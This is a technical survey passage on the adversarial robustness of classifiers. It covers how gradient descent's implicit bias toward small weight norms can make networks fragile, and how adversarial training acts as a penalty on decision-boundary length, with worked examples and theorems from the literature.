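The matching rule has little support as a guide to choosing weight penalties for deep networks. Under the rule, one would use an L1 penalty against L∞ attacks, but an L2 penalty did better in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rice and colleagues, probably because weight norms are only a loose measure of a deep network's sensitivity. A closer counterpart to the rule in deep networks is a penalty on the Jacobian in the norm that matches the attack, which Roth and colleagues tested.

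Complexity bounds have also inspired penalties for deep networks. Yin and Ruan, in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, bounded the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks using the geometrically invariant Fisher-Rao norm. They built a regulariser on that analysis, aiming to recover the clean accuracy lost during adversarial training. The optimiser and the architecture influence the norm of the weights as well as any explicit penalty, and Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, showed that they can favour a norm that does not suit the attack.

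## Small weight norms and fragile solutions

Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weight norms even when the loss doesn't penalise large weights. This makes a linear classifier more robust, because the solution with the smallest norm withstands the largest attack, as long as the norm matches the attack. In a network with a hidden layer it can reduce robustness, because solutions with small norms can be much easier to fool than other networks that fit the same data.

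### Why gradient descent widens the margin

If a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up the separating weights always lowers it. During training, the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges.

The examples nearest the decision boundary determine the direction the weights converge to. If weights of length 1 give two examples margins of 0.5 and 0.7, weights of length 10 give them losses of about 0.0067 and 0.0009. At length 100, the first loss is almost 500 million times the second. Nearly all of the gradient then comes from the nearest examples, and it turns the boundary away from them. Soudry et al. (2018) and Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the largest possible distance between the boundary and the nearest example.

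The same direction solves a minimum-norm problem:

$$\min_w \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^\top x_i\ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

If the decision boundary for a given weight direction is a distance $\gamma$ from the nearest example, the weights need a norm of $1/\gamma$ to give that example a margin of 1. The direction with the largest $\gamma$ therefore needs the smallest norm.

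### Which optimiser resists which attack

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, connected this bias to attacks in other norms. They started from a known result in robust optimisation. Among linear classifiers that separate the training data, the one that withstands the largest perturbation in a given norm has the weights with the smallest dual norm.

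They combined it with a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about steepest descent, which generalises gradient descent. Each step of steepest descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length, measured in a chosen norm. The L2 norm gives gradient descent, the L∞ norm gives sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, and the L1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. On separable data, each method converges to the separating classifier with the smallest weights in the method's own norm. That classifier is therefore the most robust to attacks measured in the dual norm.

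The table is for a single example, (1, 2), with label +1, and a classifier without an offset. It gives the size of the smallest perturbation that moves the example to the decision boundary.

| Training algorithm | Direction of the weights | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
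| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Sign gradient descent is best against L1 attacks, gradient descent against L2 attacks and coordinate descent against L∞ attacks. None of the three algorithms used attacks during training.

The theorem assumes linearly separable data, the exponential loss and step sizes below a known limit. It concerns distances from the training examples, so it does not guarantee robustness on new inputs. It also leaves out the offset, although adding a constant feature to each example fixes that.

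Architecture can change the bias even when the network still computes a linear function. Gradient descent on a linear convolutional network favours weights made up of few frequencies. Faghri and colleagues showed that these networks resist adversarial perturbations whose frequency components are each limited in size.

They also explained why adversarial training need not find the most robust classifier. Adversarial training minimises an average loss at a budget fixed in advance. It can therefore produce a classifier that gets one example wrong but is more confident on all the others, even if another classifier would get every attacked example right.

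### Adversarial training of linear classifiers

Under an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, the attack lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If some linear classifier gets every attacked training example right, gradient descent on the adversarial loss tends towards the direction that solves

$$\min_w \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^\top x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

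Li, Fang and colleagues proved in 2020 that gradient descent converges to the robust maximum-margin direction, but only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so $e^{-\sqrt d}$ is about $10^{-24}$. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) proved that gradient descent converges to the same direction for any constant step size.

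One of their datasets has two points, $x_1=(1/2,1/4)$ and $x_2=(1/2,1/2)$, both labelled +1, and an L∞ budget of 1/4. Under ordinary training, the weights converge to the direction of $x_1$, (0.894, 0.447). The weights (1.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction, give $x_1$ a margin of exactly 1 and $x_2$ a margin of 1.2, so $x_2$ has no influence on the final direction.

In adversarial training, the attacker can move each point anywhere in a square with sides of 1/2. When both weights are positive, the worst corners of the squares are (1/4, 0) for $x_1$ and (1/4, 1/4) for $x_2$. Weight on the second input adds nothing to the margin at the first corner, so adversarial training tends to the weights (1, 0).

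Both the ordinarily trained and the adversarially trained classifier withstand perturbations within the training budget. Adversarial training increases the L∞ distance from the boundary to the nearest point from 0.417 to 0.5 but reduces the L2 distance from 0.559 to 0.5, making the classifier more robust to L∞ attacks and less robust to L2 attacks.

Convergence is very slow. After $t$ steps, the first weight is about $4\ln t$ and the second about $4\ln\ln t$, up to constants, because only $x_2$ still pushes the second weight up. The error in the direction is therefore about $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice proved that this rate holds for every robustly separable dataset, and the example shows that no faster rate holds in general. After a realistic number of steps, the trained classifier will still differ noticeably from the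 one in the theorem.

### The cost of a mismatched bias

The constraints in the adversarial problem use the L1 norm, which matches the L∞ attack, but gradient descent minimises the L2 norm. For a single training example $x$, each weight in the solution is proportional to the amount by which $|x_j|$ exceeds the budget, and is zero if $|x_j|$ is below the budget.

Adversarial training by gradient descent on the example (1, 2), with a budget of 0.5, gives weights along (1, 3). The example's L∞ distance to the boundary is 1.75, compared with 1.67 after ordinary gradient descent and a maximum of 2. A budget between 1 and 2 gives the best direction, (0, 1). Adversarial training therefore fully corrects the bias of gradient descent only when the budget is large enough, whereas coordinate descent finds (0, 1) without any attack.

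The Rademacher bounds showed that the mismatch matters most when there are many inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues found that it depends on the architecture as well as the optimiser. For example, suppose a linear model writes each weight $w_j$ as a product $u_jv_j$ and trains the two factors. Since $u_j^2+v_j^2\ge2|u_jv_j|$, the smallest squared L2 norm of the factors is twice the L1 norm of $w$. Training that favours small factors therefore favours a small L1 norm, which is the right norm for robustness to L∞ attacks.

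### Slow optimisation and falling sharpness

Large step sizes speed up ordinary logistic regression. With a step size proportional to the number of steps $T$, the loss can fall to about $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps. Feng and Paudice proved that adversarial training has no such general guarantee. For every sufficiently large $T$, there is a dataset on which no constant step size brings the adversarial loss below a fixed positive value within $T$ steps. If training continues on that dataset, the loss also increases infinitely often.

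The dataset has one example, whose first input is 2 and whose other $16T^4$ inputs are $1/(4T^2)$, well below the attack budget. The attack makes these small inputs useless, so their weights should be zero. Gradient descent instead makes each of these weights jump back and forth across zero, and the penalty from their combined L1 norm exceeds the gain from the first weight. For $T=1{,}000$, the example has 16 trillion inputs. The construction rules out a uniform guarantee, but no real dataset looks like it.

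Feng and Paudice also measured sharpness in four kinds of neural network, including a residual network and a vision transformer. They trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, using squared error and full-batch gradients. In ordinary training, the sharpness hovered around the usual $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, in all but one setting. In adversarial training, with L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 4/255, it rose at first and then oscillated with a downward trend, ending well below $2/\eta$. L2 attacks gave the same pattern. Small random perturbations of the images did not, so the fall comes from the attack rather than merely from changing the images at every step.

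A model with two parameters suggests why. Its prediction is $(a+\delta)b$, the target is 0, and the attacker chooses $\delta$ with $|\delta|\le\varepsilon$. Without an attack, $a=0$ gives a perfect prediction for any $b$, and training ends at such a point with $b$ large and the sharpness close to $2/\eta$. With an attack, only $b=0$ gives a perfect prediction for every $\delta$. The sharpness there is $(|a|+\varepsilon)^2$, and Feng and Paudice proved that its limit is at most of order $\eta+\varepsilon^2$. For $\eta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this bound is of order 0.02, while the sharpness after ordinary training is close to 200.

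These results seem to conflict with the finding that the loss surface grows sharper during robust overfitting. However, Feng and Paudice kept the adversarial examples fixed when they computed the curvature, a practice that Wu and colleagues had criticised. The fall in sharpness is good evidence about how training proceeds, but it does not show that the trained networks generalise more robustly.

### Two-layer networks on nearly perpendicular data

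A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units computes

$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\,w_j^\top x+b_j)$$

Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, extended the maximum-margin result to such networks. They analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights converge in direction to a point that meets the first-order optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions, of

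$$\min\ \tfrac12\sum_j\big(\|w_j\|_2^2+b_j^2+v_j^2\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge1 \text{ for every } i$$

The point need not be the true minimum. The problem also no longer involves the distances between inputs and the decision boundary. Its objective is a large score with small weights, and in a nonlinear network a large score does not imply a large distance from the boundary.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the two can be very different. Their theorem assumes that:

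- Every input has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical input value is about 1.
- The inner product of any two different inputs is at most $p$ in absolute value.
- The number of examples $m$ is at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$.
- Each of the two labels belongs to at least a fixed fraction of the examples.

Under these assumptions, a single perturbation, added or subtracted depending on the class, fools every network that meets the KKT conditions on every training example. It is a small multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i$, the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. Subtracting it from any positive example makes the score at most −1, and adding it to any negative example makes the score at least 1. Its length is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. If the examples are almost perpendicular and $m$ is proportional to $d$, this length stays bounded as $d$ grows, while the distance between examples grows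 like $\sqrt d$.

The result holds for any number of hidden units and any initial weights from which training fits the data. Because the perturbation depends only on the data, it transfers between networks, as adversarial examples often do in practice.

Vardi and colleagues constructed a network that fits the same examples but that only a perturbation with a length of order $\sqrt d$ can fool, so this fragility is not inevitable for these data. The network has one hidden unit per example, pointing towards that example, with a negative offset that keeps the unit off at all the others. A small perturbation can then affect only one unit.

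### A worked example with 100 inputs

Their simplest illustration has $d$ perpendicular examples, half positive and half negative, each with a single nonzero input equal to $\sqrt d$. The table works it out for $d=100$, so each nonzero input is 10, and adds a third network that pools the examples of each class. All three networks give every example a margin of exactly 1. Each norm is the smallest the network can have after rescaling each unit's incoming and outgoing weights in ways that don't change the network's output.

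| Network | Squared norm of the weights | Shortest perturbation that brings a score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with a negative offset | 204 | 5 |
| One unit per example, without offsets | 20 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, without offsets | 2.8 | 1 |

The networks with smaller norms are more fragile. The offset in the first network greatly increases its norm, because each unit needs larger weights to overcome it. Without offsets, each example lies exactly at the threshold where the units for all the other examples switch on. An attacker can then slightly raise the inputs corresponding to all 50 negative examples at once, and each increase lowers the score of a positive example. Raising each input by 0.4 takes a perturbation of length 2.8 and changes the score from 1 to −1. In the first network, the same changes leave all 50 units off.

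### The idea of the proof

The KKT conditions determine the form of the hidden weights. For every unit $j$,

$$w_j=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,v_j\,s_{ij}\,x_i$$

where $\lambda_i\ge0$, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is on at example $i$, 0 if it is off, and something in between at the threshold. Units with a positive outgoing weight $v_j$ therefore point towards positive examples and away from negative ones, and units with a negative $v_j$ do the opposite.

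Suppose we move a positive example along $-\sum_i y_ix_i$. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, this lowers the input to every unit with a positive outgoing weight and raises the input to every unit with a negative one. The first group therefore cannot increase the score, and the second group decreases it only once its units are on. Vardi and colleagues show that the units in the second group cannot be far below their thresholds, so a short movement switches them on and a further short movement lowers the score by at least 2. The limit on $m$ ensures that every example starts with a margin of exactly 1, so the final score is at most −1.

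The perturbation is short because many examples each contribute a small part of it. The sum of $m$ nearly perpendicular vectors of length $\sqrt d$ has length about $\sqrt{md}$, and the proof scales this sum by about $1/m$, which gives a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$.

The theorem covers fewer than 20 random examples with 3,072 values each, because two such inputs typically have an inner product of about 55. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger datasets, with input dimension $d$ up to 1,000 and $m=d^{1.5}$ random examples, about 32,000 at the largest size. The perturbation from the theorem, rescaled to a suitable length, still changed the predicted labels of all the examples on the margin and was much shorter than $\sqrt d$. At least 92% of the examples were on the margin, allowing 10% slack. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However,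 the labels were random, so the networks had only memorised noise and had no pattern to generalise.

### Clustered data, where the same bias also generalises

Frei, Vardi et al. (2023) removed that limitation in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data come from $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. Each example is a cluster centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each input coordinate, and examples in the same cluster share a label. The training set needs about $k$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to include some from every cluster, and it may be much larger than $d$.

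They proved that, with high probability, every network that meets the KKT conditions classifies new examples almost perfectly, however many hidden units it has. The bias of training thus prevents harmful overfitting in a network with far more weights than examples. However, if each label has a fixed fraction of the clusters, a perturbation with a length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the network's answer on almost all new examples. This perturbation is a multiple of the difference between the sum of the positive centres and the sum of the negative ones.

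A robust network also exists in this setting. It has one unit per cluster and a negative offset, it classifies almost all new examples correctly, and an attacker needs a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$ to fool it. If the clusters are tight, the classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example also withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The law of robustness requires enough weights to represent a smooth function, but having that many does not ensure that training finds one.

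Frei and colleagues explain the fragility by comparing the network with a linear classifier whose weight vector is the signed sum of the centres, divided by $d$. Its score on a typical example is about 1, and its weight vector has length about $\sqrt{k/d}$ because it contains all $k$ centres. A perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/k}$ can therefore reverse the score. The trained ReLU network is not linear, but it is just as sensitive to all $k$ directions at once. The robust network responds only to the direction of the nearest cluster.

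Because of the proof's constants, typical images have too few inputs to satisfy its assumptions unless the noise is small. With noise of standard deviation 1 and only two perpendicular clusters, the assumptions require about 1.4 million inputs. With 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.08, and less if there are more clusters. The theorem explains how good generalisation and fragility can arise together, but it does not predict the robustness of a CIFAR-10 network.

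### Why weight decay inherits the problem

Both theorems concern training without a penalty, but an L2 penalty on all the weights and offsets leads to solutions of the same form. Where the gradient of the total loss plus $\lambda$ times the squared norm is zero, the hidden weights satisfy

$$w_j=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_i |L_i'|\,y_i\,v_j\,s_{ij}\,x_i$$

where $|L_i'|$ is the rate at which the loss on example $i$ falls as its margin grows. This is the formula from the proof, with $\lambda_i=|L_i'|/(2\lambda)$. Every unit is again a combination of training examples with the same pattern of signs, so the same movement pushes all the units in the harmful direction.

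As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the direction of the best penalised solution approaches that of the smallest-norm network that fits the data. That network meets the KKT conditions, so the theorems apply to it. With a stronger penalty, the examples can have different margins, and the proofs then no longer apply directly, although the formula for the weights still holds. In the worked example, the robust network's squared norm is 10 times that of the same design without offsets and about 70 times that of the pooled network, so an L2 penalty discourages it.

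The theorems are consistent with the gains from weight decay in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training, the network only has to fit the original examples, so the smallest-norm solution can be fragile around them. In adversarial training, it has to fit the attacked examples as well, so minimising the norm can select only among networks that withstand attacks within the training budget, at least on the training data. The theorems are therefore evidence against using weight decay as a substitute for adversarial training more than against combining the two.

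### Data and activations that make the bias robust

The fragility comes from grouping many unrelated clusters under one label, so it depends on the number of clusters $k$. If $k$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ is comparable to the distance between clusters, and no classifier can withstand perturbations larger than this by more than a constant factor.

Whether gradient flow finds a robust network also depends on the activation function. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, which raises the ReLU's output to a power. They proved that, for clustered data like that of Frei and colleagues, gradient flow then finds a two-layer network that generalises well and resists attacks.

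The 100-input example shows why raising each unit's output to a power helps. If the outputs are squared in the network with one unit per example and no offsets, raising 50 inputs by 0.4 each adds only 50 × 0.0016 = 0.08 to the attack, instead of 50 × 0.04 = 2. Spreading the perturbation thinly is therefore no longer effective. The shortest perturbation that brings a score to zero grows from 1.4 to 7.1, which is half the distance between a positive and a negative example, so no classifier can protect both better.

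This calculation assumes that the network has a separate unit for each example. Min and Vidal address the harder question of whether training produces such units by following how the hidden units align with the data during training. Their result is for shallow networks and idealised clusters, so it does not establish that polynomial activations would make image classifiers robust. It does show that a network with small weights need not be fragile, since the function that a small norm favours depends on the activation and the data.

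## Adversarial training as a penalty on the decision boundary

A network with small weights can be fragile because the size of its weights is only loosely related to where its decision boundary lies. Adversarial training acts on the boundary directly. For any classifier on a two-class problem with one particular loss, it is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the amount of data near the boundary.

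### An exact penalty without weights

Let the label $y$ be 0 or 1, let the classifier's output $f(x)$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the loss be $|f(x)-y|$. Write $x'$ for any input that the attacker can reach from $x$. If the label is 1, the attacker wants the lowest output within reach:

$$\max_{x'}|f(x')-1| = 1-\min_{x'}f(x') = \big(1-f(x)\big)+\big(f(x)-\min_{x'}f(x')\big)$$

If the label is 0, the attacker wants the highest:

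$$\max_{x'}|f(x')-0| = \max_{x'}f(x') = f(x)+\big(\max_{x'}f(x')-f(x)\big)$$

On each line, the ordinary loss comes first, followed by the penalty, which is never negative. If an attacker can lower the output for an input with label 1 from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so the penalty is 0.3.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, built a geometric theory on this identity. It holds for any way of measuring perturbations and any data distribution, including a finite training set. Random noise produces no such penalty, because a random change can raise or lower the loss. Bungert and colleagues showed that training on noisy inputs is ordinary training on a blurred data distribution.

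If the classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the penalty on an input is 1 when the classifier is right but the attacker can reach the decision boundary, and 0 otherwise. The average penalty is the boundary error that Zhang, Yu and colleagues separated from the clean error in their work on TRADES.

### Why the penalty measures length

The inputs that count towards the penalty lie in two strips of width $\varepsilon$, one on each side of the boundary. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a unit square and both labels are equally likely everywhere. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a straight boundary across the square has a strip of area 0.01 on each side. The classifier labels half of the inputs in each strip correctly, so the average penalty is 0.01. A winding boundary of length 3 has an average penalty of about 0.03, as long as its bends are much wider than the budget. Dividing these penalties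 by the budget gives 1 and 3, the lengths of the two boundaries.

When the data are unevenly distributed, the penalty weights each part of the boundary in proportion to the density of the data around it. Bungert and colleagues call the penalty divided by $\varepsilon$ a nonlocal perimeter, because it depends on all the data within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary.

For classifiers with outputs between 0 and 1, the corresponding quantity is a nonlocal total variation. The ordinary total variation of a function of one variable is the total distance it moves up and down. A function that rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to 0.4 has a total variation of 1.6. With several variables, total variation integrates the length of the gradient over the whole space, and for a function that takes only the values 0 and 1, it equals the length of the border between the two regions. The nonlocal version replaces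 the gradient with the largest harmful change within the budget, divided by $\varepsilon$. It equals the average perimeter of the classifiers obtained by thresholding $f$ at each value between 0 and 1.

This makes the problem convex in $f$, and thresholding an optimal $f$ gives an optimal classifier with outputs 0 and 1. Training a network is still not convex, because $f$ depends nonlinearly on the weights. The loss also has kinks wherever several perturbations tie for the worst, so Danskin's theorem does not apply there. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* deals with the kinks by letting the attacker spread each input's probability over the whole ball of perturbations instead of choosing one point. The worst case is then linear in the attacker's choice. The paper is purely theoretical, but algorithms from image denoising could be adapted to this problem.

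Unlike weight decay, the penalty changes form with the budget and does not apply in regions without data. If training examples with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, infinitely many classifiers fit them all with zero penalty. The boundary can then run anywhere through the gaps, and its position depends on something else in training. Bungert and colleagues proved that, under L2 attacks, at least one optimal classifier always has a smoothly curving boundary, but others may be jagged.

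### Which classifier a small budget selects

The most accurate classifier possible, called the Bayes classifier, gives every input its likelier label. Where both labels are equally likely, any answer is as good as another, so there can be many Bayes classifiers. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, studied which of them adversarial training approaches as the budget shrinks to zero. If $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the densities of inputs with each label, and both are continuous, the nonlocal perimeter tends to

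$$\int_{\text{boundary}}\big(\rho_0(x)+\rho_1(x)\big)\,dS$$

which is the length of the boundary weighted by the density of all the data. Robust classifiers then approach a Bayes classifier for which this weighted length is smallest, provided that its boundary is smooth enough.

For example, suppose inputs lie on a line and both labels are equally likely over a long stretch of it. Any threshold in that stretch gives the same clean error. If an adversary can move each input by up to 0.1, robust error exceeds clean error by about 3 percentage points for a threshold where the data density is 0.3, and by about 1 point where the density is 0.1. Adversarial training therefore puts the boundary where data are sparse.

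### How far the boundary moves

If one label is more likely than the others at each input, the Bayes classifier is unique, and adversarial training can only move the classifier away from it. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, measured how far it moves by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. This measure is strict, because a long thin spike has little area but a large Hausdorff distance. They proved that, with $d$ input dimensions and an adversarial budget of $\varepsilon$, the distance is at most of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. When $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.32 for two dimensions but 0.9985 for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so the bound is useless in high dimensions. They expected the true rate to be $\varepsilon$.

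Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that the distance is at most of order $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth and at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. Neither exponent depends on the number of inputs. The proof assumes that the gap between the two label densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

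A rough calculation gives the same rates. Cutting off a corner to a depth $h$ shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $h$, which lowers robust error by about $\varepsilon h$. It also misclassifies a region with area about $h^2$, where the label densities differ by about $h$, which raises the error by about $h^3$. The two effects balance when $h$ is about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For each unit of length, shifting a smooth curved boundary by $h$ lowers the error by about $\varepsilon h$ and raises it by about $h^2$, so the effects balance when $h$ is about $\varepsilon$.

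These results are consistent with the proof by Tsipras and colleagues that robustness must reduce accuracy on a particular dataset. The constants in the new bounds still grow with the number of input features, in direct proportion for smooth boundaries, so with 10,000 weak features a budget of 0.06 is not small in the sense of the theorem. Morris and colleagues also allow any classifier. They cite earlier work by Nakkiran, who argued that accuracy falls because the models used are too simple. This agrees with the finding that robust networks need more capacity, since a short boundary in the right place may still be hard for a small network to represent.

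Similar bounds hold for a finite training set if it has at least about $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For input dimension $d=10$, a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=2$, that is $10^{20}$ examples. The theory therefore describes the ideal robust classifier much better than it describes any classifier trained on images.

### Adversarial training and weight decay in one theorem

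The results so far allow any classifier and leave out the weights. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, by Yannick Lunk and three colleagues, combines the boundary penalty and weight decay in one theorem about networks trained on finite data. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, as in the previous case, and an offset on its output. Unit $i$ has incoming weights $w_i$, an offset $b_i$ and an outgoing weight $a_i$.

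With $n$ training examples, the objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n L\big(f(x_j),y_j\big)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^m\big(a_i^2+\|w_i\|_2^2\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon$ is the nonlocal total variation, averaged over the training examples. The weight decay leaves out the offsets $b_i$, as is usual.

In the theorem, the number of examples and the number of units grow without limit while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. The ratio $\lambda/\varepsilon$ must tend to a positive constant $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon$ must not shrink too fast. With $m=n$, for instance, both $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ can equal $n^{-1/3}$, which gives $\alpha=1$. The trained networks then approach a function that has the smallest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, minimises

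$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\rho(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

where $\rho=\rho_0+\rho_1$ is the density of the data. The first term is the average dual norm of the gradient of the network's output. The second, called the Barron seminorm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which any two-layer network, however wide, can compute $f$.

When the objective is divided by $\varepsilon$, any excess of the loss over its minimum is divided by a number that goes to zero, so only functions with the smallest possible loss remain. The total variation then has weight 1 and the weight decay has weight $\lambda/\varepsilon$, and together they determine which of these functions is selected. The proof also needs weight decay to keep the weights bounded.

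For a linear function and an L∞ attack, this is the combination of L1 and L2 norms already described for linear models:

$$\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$$

The L2 norm is not squared, because one hidden unit with an offset large enough to keep it always switched on can compute a linear function with weights $w$, and the best split of $w$ between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights gives a penalty of exactly $\|w\|_2$.

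The combined penalty can reverse the preference for fragile networks in the earlier example with 100 perpendicular inputs. The results in the table are for L2 attacks, with no weight decay on the offsets, and assume that the data form a small cloud around each example.

| Network | Weight-decay term | Average gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with a negative offset (robust) | 20 | 0.20 |
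| One unit per example, without offsets | 10 | 0.71 |
| One unit per class, without offsets | 1.4 | 0.85 |

The robust network has the lowest total for $\alpha$ below about 0.035, so whether a weight penalty helps or hurts depends on its strength relative to the attack budget. The example is only an illustration, because it compares three networks and does not meet all the theorem's conditions.

### What the theorem leaves open

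The objective equals adversarial training only for the absolute-error loss with outputs between 0 and 1, or for the zero-one loss. With cross-entropy, the loss used in practice, it is a variant of adversarial training that resembles TRADES. Bungert and colleagues had already noted that the exact penalty for cross-entropy involves the logarithm of the output and is harder to interpret. On confident examples, the penalty in standard adversarial training fades, as in the linear case, while the total variation still penalises the gradient of $f$ in full.

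Whether there are several optimal functions to select from also depends on the loss. Cross-entropy is strictly convex in the output, so at most one function can have the smallest expected loss. With absolute error, the best output is 1 where label 1 is more likely, 0 where label 0 is more likely, and anything in between where they are equally likely. A two-layer network is continuous, so it can reach the smallest loss only if a region where both labels are equally likely separates the two classes. The theorem assumes that such an optimal function exists, so it is better evidence for the form of the combined penalty than for the claim that this selection happens in ordinary image classification.

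The theorem also applies only to the best weights, or to weights whose objective exceeds the best by much less than $\varepsilon$, and gradient descent may not find them. It describes a limit in which, among other conditions, $(\log n)^{3/2}/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ vanishes. For $\varepsilon=n^{-1/3}$, this quantity is still about 5 at a million examples and falls below 1 only at about 30 trillion. The proof covers a single hidden layer. Lunk and colleagues expect it to extend to deep residual networks but have not proved this.

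### Sparse input gradients

Saliency maps show how strongly each pixel affects a class score, usually by displaying the gradient. They look like noise in ordinary networks but are cleaner and concentrated on fewer pixels in adversarially trained ones. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) connected adversarial training with sparse and stable explanations. To explain why the maps are cleaner, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues proposed in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) that a map matches its image better the farther the image is from the decision boundary, which is strictly true for linear models.

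The combined penalty may explain why L∞ training has this effect, because it penalises the L1 norm of the gradient, which favours gradients with few large values. An L∞ attacker can move an input farther across a diagonal boundary than across a vertical or horizontal one. A diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has length 1.41 but is penalised as if its length were 2, the same as a staircase between those points.

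Lunk and colleagues first checked this on a square of two-dimensional data, with both labels equally likely in a central zone. Ordinary training produced a very winding boundary there. Total-variation training and standard adversarial training, both with L∞ attacks, produced short boundaries that ran partly parallel to the axes. With L2 attacks, the boundaries were short but roughly diagonal.

They then trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. They measured the gradient's Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 if all its values have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. It was 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after total-variation training. A list of 3,072 independent Gaussian values scores about 0.21, so adversarial and total-variation training made the gradients less even but hardly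 sparse in the everyday sense.

The same trend appeared in deeper networks, an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. As the L∞ training budget grew, the average L1 norm of the gradients fell and more of their values were close to zero, though very few were exactly zero. Shrinking the whole gradient also increases the number of small values, so this count can mislead. Hoyer sparsity, which does not change with scale, also rose with the budget. Even small budgets made the gradients sparser while clean accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

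Two further experiments on CIFAR-10 support the dual-norm explanation. Adversarial training with L2 attacks did not make the gradients sparser, and at larger budgets it slightly lowered their Hoyer sparsity. Varying the weight decay in ordinary training hardly changed the sparsity and gave no robustness to a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. These deep networks used cross-entropy and a weight decay that stayed fixed as the budget changed, so the experiments do not test the limit in the theorem. They do show that the attack norm shapes the gradients of deep networks as the penalty predicts.
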